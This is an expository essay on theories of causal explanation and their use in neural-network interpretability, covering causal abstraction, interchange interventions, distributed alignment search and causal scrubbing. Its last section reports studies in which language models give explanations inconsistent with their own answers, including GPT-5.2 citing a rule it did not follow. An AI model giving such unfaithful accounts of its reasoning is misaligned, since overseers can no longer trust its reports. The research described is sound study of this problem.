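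The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that more history can improve an explanation. For example, after explaining a plant's height by the water it received, one can explain why it received that much. Similarly, a network's training can explain why its weights have their values. However, we learn from a bare statement that one event caused another only what would have happened without the cause, not how the effect would have varied if the cause had been different in various ways. So on their view, learning that certain data produced a network's weights adds to an explanation of its answers, but does not replace an account of how the answers depend on the weights.

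### Why a complete trace can be the wrong explanation

Many philosophers, including Woodward, want an explanation to be proportional as well as deep. A proportional explanation cites as much detail as the outcome depends on, and no more. Judged by depth alone, the best explanation of the equality network would be its full list of 14,402 numbers, because we can use the list to answer more what-if questions than we can with the three-gate circuit.

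The standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. Someone shows it a scarlet card and it pecks. The best explanation is that the card was red. Saying that it pecked because the card was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson card. Saying that it pecked because the card was coloured is too vague, since it would have ignored a blue one.

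Suppose the equality network answers yes on (A, A, B, B). A complete trace would correctly list 40 input numbers, 200 hidden-layer activations and every step of arithmetic. But if the network has learned the task, almost any of those numbers could have been different without changing the answer, because any other two matching pairs would also have produced a yes. The answer depends on whether the two pairs have the same relation, and the trace doesn't include that fact. Someone could discover it by changing the input many times, but then they would be finding the explanation themselves rather than getting it from the trace.

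Marcellesi argues that explanatory depth conflicts with proportionality, and that what Hitchcock and Woodward call depth is only predictive power. The equality network shows how the two can conflict, because the full list of weights does best on depth and badly on proportionality. Woodward could reply that an explanation can be good in more than one way. Hitchcock and Woodward already accept that a deeper theory is sometimes less accurate than a simple rule of thumb. But that reply doesn't settle how much predictive power to give up for a simpler explanation, a choice that people who study networks often face.

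Marcellesi also argues that Woodward's account fails to exclude irrelevant factors, although it was supposed to exclude them in the case of Mr Jones. In a familiar puzzle, a variable is 1 when a magician casts a spell on some salt and drops it in water, and 0 when the salt is left alone and dry. Changing this variable changes whether the salt dissolves, so the spell seems to be part of the explanation. We can solve this by using separate variables for the spell and the water, but only if we already suspect that they should be separate. Similarly, if a researcher always changes a group of activations together, irrelevant ones could seem to be part of the explanation.

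Marcellesi prefers a slightly modified version of the account by Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science and critic of Woodward. Strevens starts with a detailed causal story that implies the outcome. He then removes or blurs every detail that isn't needed to imply the outcome, and what is left is the explanation. In the salt example, this removes the spell. For the equality network, it would ideally reduce the long trace to the fact that both pairs match. The method is hard to apply to a large network, though, because one has to know which details can be removed or blurred.

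### The charge of circularity

Woodward says that *X* causes *Y* if *Y* would change under some intervention on *X*, and he defines an intervention in terms of causes. He accepts that this does not reduce causation to anything simpler, but denies that the apparent circularity is a problem. To test whether *X* causes *Y*, one needs to know how the intervention works and what else affects *Y*, but not, in advance, whether *X* does.

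A reviewer of the 2003 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts this defence for a theory of how to test causal claims. But Woodward also intends his theory to be an account of what causal claims mean, and the reviewer cannot see how the circularity could be harmless there. Strevens raised the related problem that Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables, so a critic can ask what makes a causal claim true of the world rather than of somebody's model.

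Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, thinks that Woodward gave up too soon on a definition that does not mention causes. Building on an idea of Tim Maudlin's, he suggests taking the complete physical state of the world at one moment, changing it in one place and letting the laws of physics run forward. Nobody can do this with the world, but a researcher can do almost exactly this with a network by stopping the computation at one layer, changing a number and letting the rest of the arithmetic run. The objection that Woodward's definition is circular therefore matters less for networks than for economies or brains. Researchers can read what depends on what inside a network from its code, so they don't have to infer it.

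Hall also complains that Woodward says little about how to choose the variables, and this complaint applies fully to networks. Hall's example is water flowing down rapids, which has no obvious parts, so there are many equally good ways to divide it up. A network does have obvious parts, its units, but these may be the wrong variables if one unit carries several pieces of information at once.

Hall also observes that when we ask what would have happened without some event, we usually have a default in mind, such as a neuron staying dormant if it had not fired. Many activations in a neural network have no such default. If a unit's activation is always between 2 and 3, it isn't clear what it would mean for the unit to be "off".

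### Changing a variable that consists of other variables

The high-level variables that interest researchers, such as whether the first pair matches, consist of many activations. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner has argued that Woodward's own conditions make it impossible to intervene on such variables. He was writing about the mind and the brain, but the argument works the same way for a network.

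In the tiny network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, let *M* stand for whether the first two activations are both zero, which happens exactly when the first pair matches. Changing *M* requires changing at least one of the two activations. But each activation affects the answer, and neither is *M* itself or an effect of *M*. Changing *M* therefore always changes another cause of the answer, which breaks the condition that an intervention must affect the answer only through the variable it sets. So nobody can intervene on *M*, and on Woodward's definition *M* does not cause anything. If thoughts depend on the brain in this way, the same reasoning would show that thoughts never cause actions.

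Woodward replied that the condition is there to rule out confounding, as when healthier patients get the drug, and that he had never meant it to apply to the things that make up a variable. The two activations do not confound *M*, because *M* could not change without them. He revised his definition to allow for this. Baumgartner objected that under the revised definition, if *M* and the activations always change together, no experiment can show whether *M* causes the answer or only accompanies the activations that cause it.

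Experiments can show whether it matters how one changes *M*, though Baumgartner may be right that they cannot settle this as a question of metaphysics. When all four objects are identical, setting either the first or the second activation to 1 changes the answer to "no". For these two changes, it is enough to know the value of *M*.

Total cholesterol is a well-known case where this fails. It includes both LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have different relations to heart disease, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which one is raised. When a proposed variable in a network has the same problem, researchers have good reason to split it or drop it, even if the dispute between Baumgartner and Woodward remains unresolved.

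### When a part belongs to a mechanism

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, used interventions to decide which parts of a system belong to the mechanism for something it does. On his account, which he calls mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole system does and changing what the system does also changes the part. For example, damaging a brain region might impair memory, while giving someone a memory task might make the region more active.

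For a network, the first test is to overwrite an activation and see whether the answer changes. The second is to give the network a different task or input and see whether the activation changes. In the circuit with D1, changing the first pair of objects can change D1, but overwriting D1 never changes the answer. D1 passes only the second test, so Craver's criterion gives no reason to include it in the mechanism.

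The second test faces Baumgartner's problem. The system's behaviour consists partly of what its parts do, so an experimenter cannot change the behaviour first and then wait for the parts to respond. In later work with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich, Craver interpreted the test more modestly. On this reading, the experimenter changes the input that starts the behaviour, and the two tests together are evidence that the part lies on a causal path from that input to the output. This suits networks well because researchers can control the input exactly and follow every path from it.

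### Applying the account to language models

Millière and Buckner base their account of how to study language models on Woodward. They are wary of probing, a common method in which researchers train a separate small classifier to read some fact, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. They compare it to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might succeed, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. A successful probe shows that information is present, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it.

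Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses information about relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. In "the keys that the man lost are here", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with "man", so it helps to know that "man" is inside a relative clause. They hid the verb and trained probes to find directions in BERT's activations that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then moved the hidden verb's activations along those directions to represent the verb as inside or outside a relative clause, while leaving the other information in place. BERT's agreement errors changed as grammatical theory would predict, which is evidence that it uses this information.

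Millière and Buckner also discuss interchange interventions. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If copying one component's activations from a run on a prompt about France changes the output to "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. This result passes the minimum test for a cause, but by Woodward's standard it explains little on its own. The explanation would be better if we knew that copying the component's activations from a run on any country produces that country's capital, and better still if we knew when this stops working.

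Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends a similar approach and cites Stefan Buijsman, who draws on Woodward to argue that an explanation of an AI system's decision should cover a range of what-if questions. One of Rabiza's examples is work at OpenAI by Nick Cammarata and colleagues on the parts of an image classifier that detect curves. After working out how these parts seemed to work, the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand to do the same thing. The artificial curve detectors responded to test images much as the originals did. This is a demanding test of whether the researchers understood the mechanism, although two mechanisms can respond alike to the same images and still work differently.

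Rabiza also considers an objection based on Craver's requirement that a complete mechanistic explanation include every relevant part. A description of a network's arithmetic leaves out the computer chips that perform it. Rabiza answers that such a description, though incomplete, can be a useful sketch of a mechanism. Woodward's account suggests a stronger answer. Replacing one chip with another does not change the network's output as long as the calculations come out the same, so leaving out the chip is no more of a defect than leaving out whether the charged wire is copper or iron.

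Suppose someone proposes the three-gate circuit as an explanation of the trained equality network. On Woodward's account, they must say which activations correspond to each gate, so that other people can change those activations. The circuit must then correctly predict the network's answer over some range of inputs and changes. To satisfy proportionality, they should also show that the details they left out make no difference to the answer within that range. They do not have to say how the network was trained. Woodward's account does not include a method for matching three gates to 200 activations. The theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to provide one.

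## The causal abstraction view: a simpler model must predict the network's response to interventions

*Causal Abstraction* proposes a test of whether a short algorithm that people can follow faithfully describes a network. We pair each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network, change that part, make the matching change to the algorithm, and compare the results. If the results agree for every change that the pairing covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

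One of the paper's examples is a network that takes two positive numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and outputs the larger one. It has three hidden units:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>),  *h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>).

The output is half their sum. For the inputs 7 and 4, the units have values 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. One possible explanation is that *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> record which number is larger, and the network then outputs that number. Another is that they record the gap between the numbers, and the network adds half the gap to half the sum. Both explanations give the right output for every pair of positive numbers.

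To decide between them, we can run the network on 9 and 1, where *h*<sub>1</sub> is 8 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0, and copy both activations into the run on 7 and 4. If the units record which number is larger, the output should stay at 7, because the first number is larger in both runs. If they record the gap, the output should be half of 8 plus half of 11, which is 9.5. The network outputs 9.5. *Causal Abstraction* presents the first explanation, that the units record which number is larger, as an abstraction of this network, but that explanation fails the paper's own test. The mistake is easy to make because the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal it.

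### Translating states and interventions

In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined what it takes for two causal models to be consistent descriptions of one system, and *Causal Abstraction* adapts their definition to neural networks. Let *L* be the low-level model, here the network, and *H* the high-level model, here the algorithm. A function *τ* translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and a function *ω* translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. Then *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if

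*τ*(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* that *ω* translates. Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the state that *L* reaches after intervention *i*. It must therefore make no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

The definition also requires every state of *H*, and every intervention on *H* that we want to consider, to be the translation of a state or intervention in *L*. Otherwise *H* could have variables with no counterpart in the network. And if one intervention on *L* sets everything that another sets and more, the same must be true of their translations.

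The condition is demanding only when *ω* translates changes to the activations as well as changes to the inputs. If *ω* translates only changes to the inputs, any algorithm with the right outputs will pass, because *τ* can compute the algorithm's other variables from the inputs.

A system can have several correct abstractions at different levels of detail, because an exact transformation of an exact transformation is also an exact transformation of the original system. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. We can ignore the individual comparisons and keep only the list after each pass, or ignore the passes too and keep only the sorted list.

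### Grouping activations into variables

Exact transformation puts few constraints on *τ*, so it does not guarantee that each high-level variable summarises a particular group of low-level ones, as is usually expected of an abstraction. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave examples of exact transformations where this fails, and defined a stricter relation called constructive abstraction. Anyone who claims that *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* has to give an alignment between them.

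1. Assign each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables. The sets may not overlap.
2. Put any low-level variables that remain into a leftover set, which the high-level model ignores.
3. For each high-level variable, state which settings of its low-level variables count as which of its values. Some settings may have no meaning at the high level.

These choices fix *τ* and *ω*, and *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if the equation above then holds.

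*Causal Abstraction* proves that every alignment consists of dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging some of the values of each group. The theory handles proportionality by merging values. For the pigeon that pecks at anything red, we can merge scarlet and crimson into one value because both have the same effect. We cannot merge all combinations of LDL and HDL cholesterol with the same total, because a single value of "total cholesterol" would then have different effects on heart disease and the equation would fail.

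### The hierarchical equality network by hand

The small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built for hierarchical equality has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>),  *h*<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>),  *h*<sub>4</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>).

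At most one of *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two objects. Call this sum *p*, and let *q* be the sum of *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>. The second hidden layer computes

*k*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*p* − *q*),  *k*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*q* − *p*),  *k*<sub>3</sub> = *p*,  *k*<sub>4</sub> = *q*,

and the output is

*y* = ReLU(*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> − 0.99*k*<sub>3</sub> − 0.99*k*<sub>4</sub>) = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

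An output of zero means the two pairs have the same relation, and anything above zero means they don't. If every object is a 0 or a 1, there are four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | \|*p* − *q*\| | 0.99(*p* + *q*) | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | equal | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| equal | different | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | yes |

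The last two weights have to be close to −1 but not exactly −1. At exactly −1 the output would always be zero, and at +0.99 the last row would give 1.98, so the network would give the wrong answer, no.

We can now align this network with the three-gate circuit. We match gate B1 to *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, and it has the value 1 when they are equal. We match gate B2 to *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> in the same way. We match gate C to the output, and it has the value 1 when *y* is zero. The whole second hidden layer goes into the leftover set.

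On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the first-layer activations are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 0.01, which means no. On (1, 0, 0, 0), *h*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0. If we copy these two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1), *p* and *q* are both 1 and the output falls to 0, which means yes. In the circuit, (1, 1, 0, 1) makes B1 equal to 1 and B2 equal to 0, so C is 0. On (1, 0, 0, 0), B1 is 0. If we copy that value into the circuit's run on (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 and B2 are both 0 and C becomes 1, which also means yes. The circuit therefore correctly predicts the network's answer after the intervention, even though that answer is wrong for the actual input.

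The alignment fails for some values we could write into the network. Suppose we set *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> both to 1 while the second pair matches. The two activations are equal, so B1 should be 1 and the answer should be yes. But *p* is now 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network answers no. *Causal Abstraction* avoids this problem by giving a meaning only to activations that some input produces, and no input makes both activations 1. Copying can still combine activations that never occur together, and critics doubt whether a network's response to such combinations shows how it normally works.

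The inputs also matter, because the circuit is an exact abstraction of the network for objects that are 0 or 1, but not for all numbers. On (200, 0, 1, 0) both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes, but *p* is 200 and *q* is 1, and the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The network makes this mistake whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

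We could check the small network by algebra, but researchers have to test a trained network with experiments. An interchange intervention for one high-level variable works like this.

1. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Run the network on the source and save the activations that the alignment assigns to the variable.
3. Run the network on the base, replace those activations with the saved ones, and let the rest of the computation continue.
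4. In the high-level model, run the base with the variable set to the value it has on the source.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these checks in which the outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing, and the score is the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level model give the same answer.

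Researchers can learn what a pair of activations in the network represents without guessing. They run an input through both the network and the simpler model and note the value of the high-level variable. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, the abstraction fails immediately.

The small network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 combinations of base and source for each gate, and the circuit correctly predicts the network's output for all of them. *Causal Abstraction* also has a larger version in which the objects are three shapes, each represented by a pair of numbers. That version has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations for each gate and 531,441 when the two gates take their values from different sources. A program confirmed that the circuit predicts every case correctly.

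The score is useful only if we know what a bad alignment would get. Suppose we wrongly align B1 with *h*<sub>1</sub> alone in the small network. When the source begins with (0, 1), *h*<sub>1</sub> is zero, just as it is for a matching pair, so copying it does not transfer the information that the objects differ. When the base begins with (0, 1), *h*<sub>2</sub> stays at 1, so the network still treats the pair as different whatever we copy. The outputs agree in 176 of the 256 combinations of base and source, or 69%. An activation with no effect would score 50%, because the base and the source have the same value of B1 half the time. A score of 69% is closer to that than to the score of a correct alignment, even though the network makes no mistakes on these inputs.

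Interchange intervention accuracy is one of several ways to measure an approximate abstraction. Defining such a measure requires choosing how to compare the two results, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the comparisons into a single number. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs and takes an average. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the largest disagreement instead. An average may be enough for a scientist who wants a rough picture, but it could hide a rare failure that matters a great deal for safety.

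When the score is slightly below 100%, it may be unclear whether the network or the explanation is at fault. Suppose a trained network behaves like the three-gate circuit except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as equal, and so sometimes gives the wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a circuit with this error built in would match the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements the faulty circuit. They think the correct circuit may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and may be what the network would move towards if something corrected its errors. It also lets us say that the network misrepresents the two objects as equal, which would make no sense if we counted the error as part of the algorithm.

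### Choosing different variables

Constructive abstraction works for the hand-built network because each gate has its own units. In a trained network, the same unit may carry part of the information for both B1 and B2, in which case the units cannot be divided into separate sets for B1 and B2.

*Causal Abstraction* therefore allows us to translate the network into different variables before grouping them. A translation rewrites the activations as another list of numbers that we can always convert back. For example, we could describe a three-digit number by its separate digits. Changing 345 to 745 then sets one variable and leaves the other two alone, although in the original description it changes the only variable.

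An operation on a network counts as setting a variable in this way only if it passes two tests. If we set two different variables, the order should not matter, and if we set the same variable twice, only the last value should remain. Changing a digit to a chosen value passes both tests, but flipping a switch fails the second because flipping it twice returns it to its original position.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use this idea to say what it means for a system to implement a computation, a question that philosophers have long asked about the brain. David Chalmers proposed in the 1990s that the parts of the system must have the same pattern of causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this precise by saying that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They argue that this provides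 what Woodward requires, because someone who knows the translation can use the algorithm to work out how to change the system and what will result.

By this definition, the circuit in which D2 computes the whole answer implements the same algorithm as the original three-gate circuit, even though D1 seemed irrelevant. To translate it, we keep D1 and replace D2 with a new variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. The new variable is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the translated circuit is identical to the original.

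To force B1 to 1, we must fix D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it compares only the third and fourth objects. The circuit had no separate part for that comparison until we added one, so we have supplied some of the algorithm ourselves. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the intuition that such a circuit does not really use the algorithm, but they prefer to keep the definition broad and say that some true claims about implementation explain very little. An implementation claim is therefore informative only if we know how complicated a translation it needs, because nearly any algorithm would qualify if there were no limit on the translation.

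### Distributed alignment search

In practice, researchers usually consider only rotations, which turn the axes of the activation space without stretching it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a suitable rotation.

They illustrate the idea with a network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It has two hidden units and no ReLU step:

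*h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.94*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.34*x*<sub>2</sub>  and  *h*<sub>2</sub> = 0.34*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.94*x*<sub>2</sub>.

These numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs yes if *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 1.8 is above zero, which is true only for the input (1, 1).

Suppose we guess that *h*<sub>1</sub> stands for the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm predicts yes, because changing the first input to 1 makes both inputs 1. The activations are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0.60 on the source. Copying that value into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs no and the guess fails.

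Now we rotate both pairs of activations back by 20 degrees before copying anything. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). We copy the first coordinate from the source, which turns the base into (1, 1), and rotate the result forward again to get activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum minus 1.8 is 0.08, so the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. The network represents each input along its own direction in the space of activations rather than in its own unit.

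Here we knew the angle in advance, but for a layer of *n* units in a trained network, the rotation is an unknown *n* × *n* matrix *Q*. The search starts with some *Q* and repeats these steps.

1. Pick a base and a source, and run the network on both to get the layer's activations *h*<sub>base</sub> and *h*<sub>source</sub>.
2. Rotate both: *r*<sub>base</sub> = *Q*<sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>base</sub> and *r*<sub>source</sub> = *Q*<sup>T</sup>*h*<sub>source</sub>.
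3. In *r*<sub>base</sub>, replace the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable with those from *r*<sub>source</sub>. Call the result *r*′.
4. Rotate back to *h*′ = *Qr*′, put *h*′ into the run on the base, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust *Q* by gradient descent to make the network's output closer to what the high-level model predicts for the same interchange.

The quantity that gradient descent reduces is

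loss(*Q*) = Σ CE(network's output with *h*′, high-level model's output after the matching interchange),

where the sum runs over the chosen bases and sources. CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the predicted answer. The network's own weights never change. The search also aims at the algorithm's predictions, not at correct answers, so it may have to make the network give answers that are wrong for its input.

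Before this method, researchers had to test groups of units one at a time. In the equality network with 200 hidden units, each unit could belong to B1, to B2 or to neither, which makes about 10<sup>95</sup> possible alignments. Gradient descent avoids that search. But fitting *Q* is also a kind of training, so a high score means more on inputs that weren't used in the fitting.

### What the search found in trained networks

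Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network on hierarchical equality until it solved the task perfectly, then tested whether it computed the two comparisons separately. No grouping of its units gave a direct constructive abstraction. After a rotation, however, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, so the network responds to these interventions as the three-gate circuit predicts. Its weights are still very different from those of the hand-built version.

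A perfect score does not always show what the copied activations represent. In the same paper's second task, a language model reads two sentences that differ in one word and decides whether the first makes the second true. The search found a part of the model that seemed to represent whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", again with an accuracy of 100%. But this part could be divided into separate representations of the two words. Copying both representations also copies the relation between the words, so the test gives the same result whether the model represents the relation itself or only the two words.

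The equality network's perfect score could have raised the same doubt, because copying the first two objects would also copy whether they match. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that they could not divide the representation of the match into representations of the two objects. This finding is better evidence than the score that the network compares each pair and then works with the result. Their conclusion that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm" depends on this finding as much as on the score.

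Also in 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that had to say whether a price lay between two other amounts. They reported that it used two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit. Alpaca is weak by current standards, but the study showed that the search could work on a general-purpose language model, not only on a small network trained for one task. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe later work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear translations to predict how well language models would do on altered versions of a task, such as the price task with Turkish lira instead of dollars. The models tended to succeed when they processed the new input with the algorithm they already used.

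A 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of finding high-level variables in language models. Distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a longer list of mostly zero numbers, did no better than the original units. This is partly because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations without being given the variables researchers are looking for, whereas distributed alignment search starts with a particular algorithm. Distributed alignment search is therefore good for testing a hypothesis, but researchers have to supply the hypothesis themselves.

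Rotations may not always be enough to separate the variables a network stores. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. In some of them, a vector's direction encoded the symbol and its size encoded the symbol's position in the list. The vectors for the same symbol at different positions then lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. This is weak evidence that there are none, because most of the studies they cite looked only for linear structure.

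### Patching, ablation and causal scrubbing

Many methods for studying networks change activations, and *Causal Abstraction* argues that they all test for some abstraction, often a very simple one. Activation patching is usually another name for an interchange intervention, though some researchers use the term for any change to the activations. Researchers often use activation patching to measure how much of an input's effect passes through one component.

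Copying one component's activations from a prompt about France might change a model's answer from "Berlin" to "Paris". If copying them has the same effect as changing the whole prompt, and the same is true for other pairs of prompts, then the effect passes entirely through that component. The high-level model is then a chain of three variables, in which the input affects the component and the component affects the output. This chain shows where the information passes but not how the network uses it. Path patching narrows the test by letting the copied activations affect only certain later components while the rest behave as before.

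Ablation means disabling a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. The corresponding high-level model has a switch with two positions. It predicts the network's ordinary output when the switch is off and a specific failure when it is on, such as bad captions for pictures of dogs and normal captions for everything else. If the network fails in exactly this way after the ablation, the model is an abstraction of the network. The result suggests that the component matters for recognising dogs, but the high-level model has no variable for dogs, so it cannot show what the component does with information about them.

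Researchers also use ablation to test whether a small circuit inside a network is enough for some behaviour. They disable every connection outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also replaces activations inside the circuit. It starts with a hypothesis about which parts of the network correspond to which variables of a high-level model. Connections that should not matter under this hypothesis get activations from random inputs, while the rest get activations from inputs chosen at random among those that give the relevant variable the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

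Suppose we hypothesize that *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> in the small equality network record only whether the first pair matches. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), we can replace their activations with those from (0, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair also matches. Both activations are still zero, so the output is still 0.01, as the hypothesis predicts.

Causal scrubbing tests the whole network at once, so it can reveal a connection that the hypothesis wrongly leaves out. But it never gives a high-level variable a new value and checks whether the output changes accordingly, so it can miss a hypothesis that attributes too much information to an activation. For example, if the hypothesis were that *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> record exactly what the first two objects are, scrubbing would swap activations only between inputs that begin with the same two objects. Nothing would change, and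 the false hypothesis would get a perfect score. The same hypothesis would fail as part of an alignment, because both activations are zero on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), and the same activations cannot stand for two different pairs of objects.

The simplest high-level model has only an input and an output. LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, fits a simple model of this kind to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. It gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same outputs, whatever happens inside them. *Causal Abstraction* treats this as a serious limitation, while the inventors of LIME regarded it as an advantage.

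## The view that predicting outputs on new inputs is enough

One can go further than LIME's inventors and claim that no explanation needs to describe a network's internals. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict the network's outputs on inputs they haven't tried, so it only has to support counterfactuals about inputs.

The case for this view starts from how people use networks. A doctor who asks a language model about a patient sees only its answer. She may want to know whether the answer would change if the patient were ten years older, but she will never overwrite an activation. If two accounts of the activations predict the same output for every input, she has no reason to care which one is true.

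Such predictions are also easy to check. Anyone who can send a model a question can change the question and send it again, even if the model's owner keeps the weights secret. Testing a proposed algorithm by interchange interventions requires access to the activations, an alignment, and a decision about how complicated the alignment may be.

### Scoring explanations by the predictions they allow

Researchers call an explanation simulatable if people who read it can predict the model's output. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model then says that penguins can't fly, its explanation is bad, even though that answer is correct.

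In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslims and don't eat pork. It then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. The study measured how often such inconsistencies occur.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes several related questions.
3. People read the explanation and say what it implies the model will answer to each question, or that it implies nothing.
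4. The researchers put the questions to the model. The explanation's precision is the share of the implied answers that the model actually gives.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models justify answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They also asked people to rate how convincing the explanations were, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01).

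A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, though, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without the explanation. Later studies therefore collect two predictions. In the version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, the predictor makes the first prediction from the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and the second after seeing the explanation as well.

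Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this design on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions described patients, employees or moral dilemmas, and each altered question differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models made the predictions. If *A* is their accuracy, the score is

(*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>),

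which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, scores 30%.

All 18 models' explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%. But in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

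To test whether the models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The scores, which had been 30% to 36%, fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied. The explanations may help mainly by giving sensible reasons for an answer, which several models would share.

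Some of the shortfall arises because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, rather than because of the explanations. Even a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would have scored only 78% for one of the models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation.

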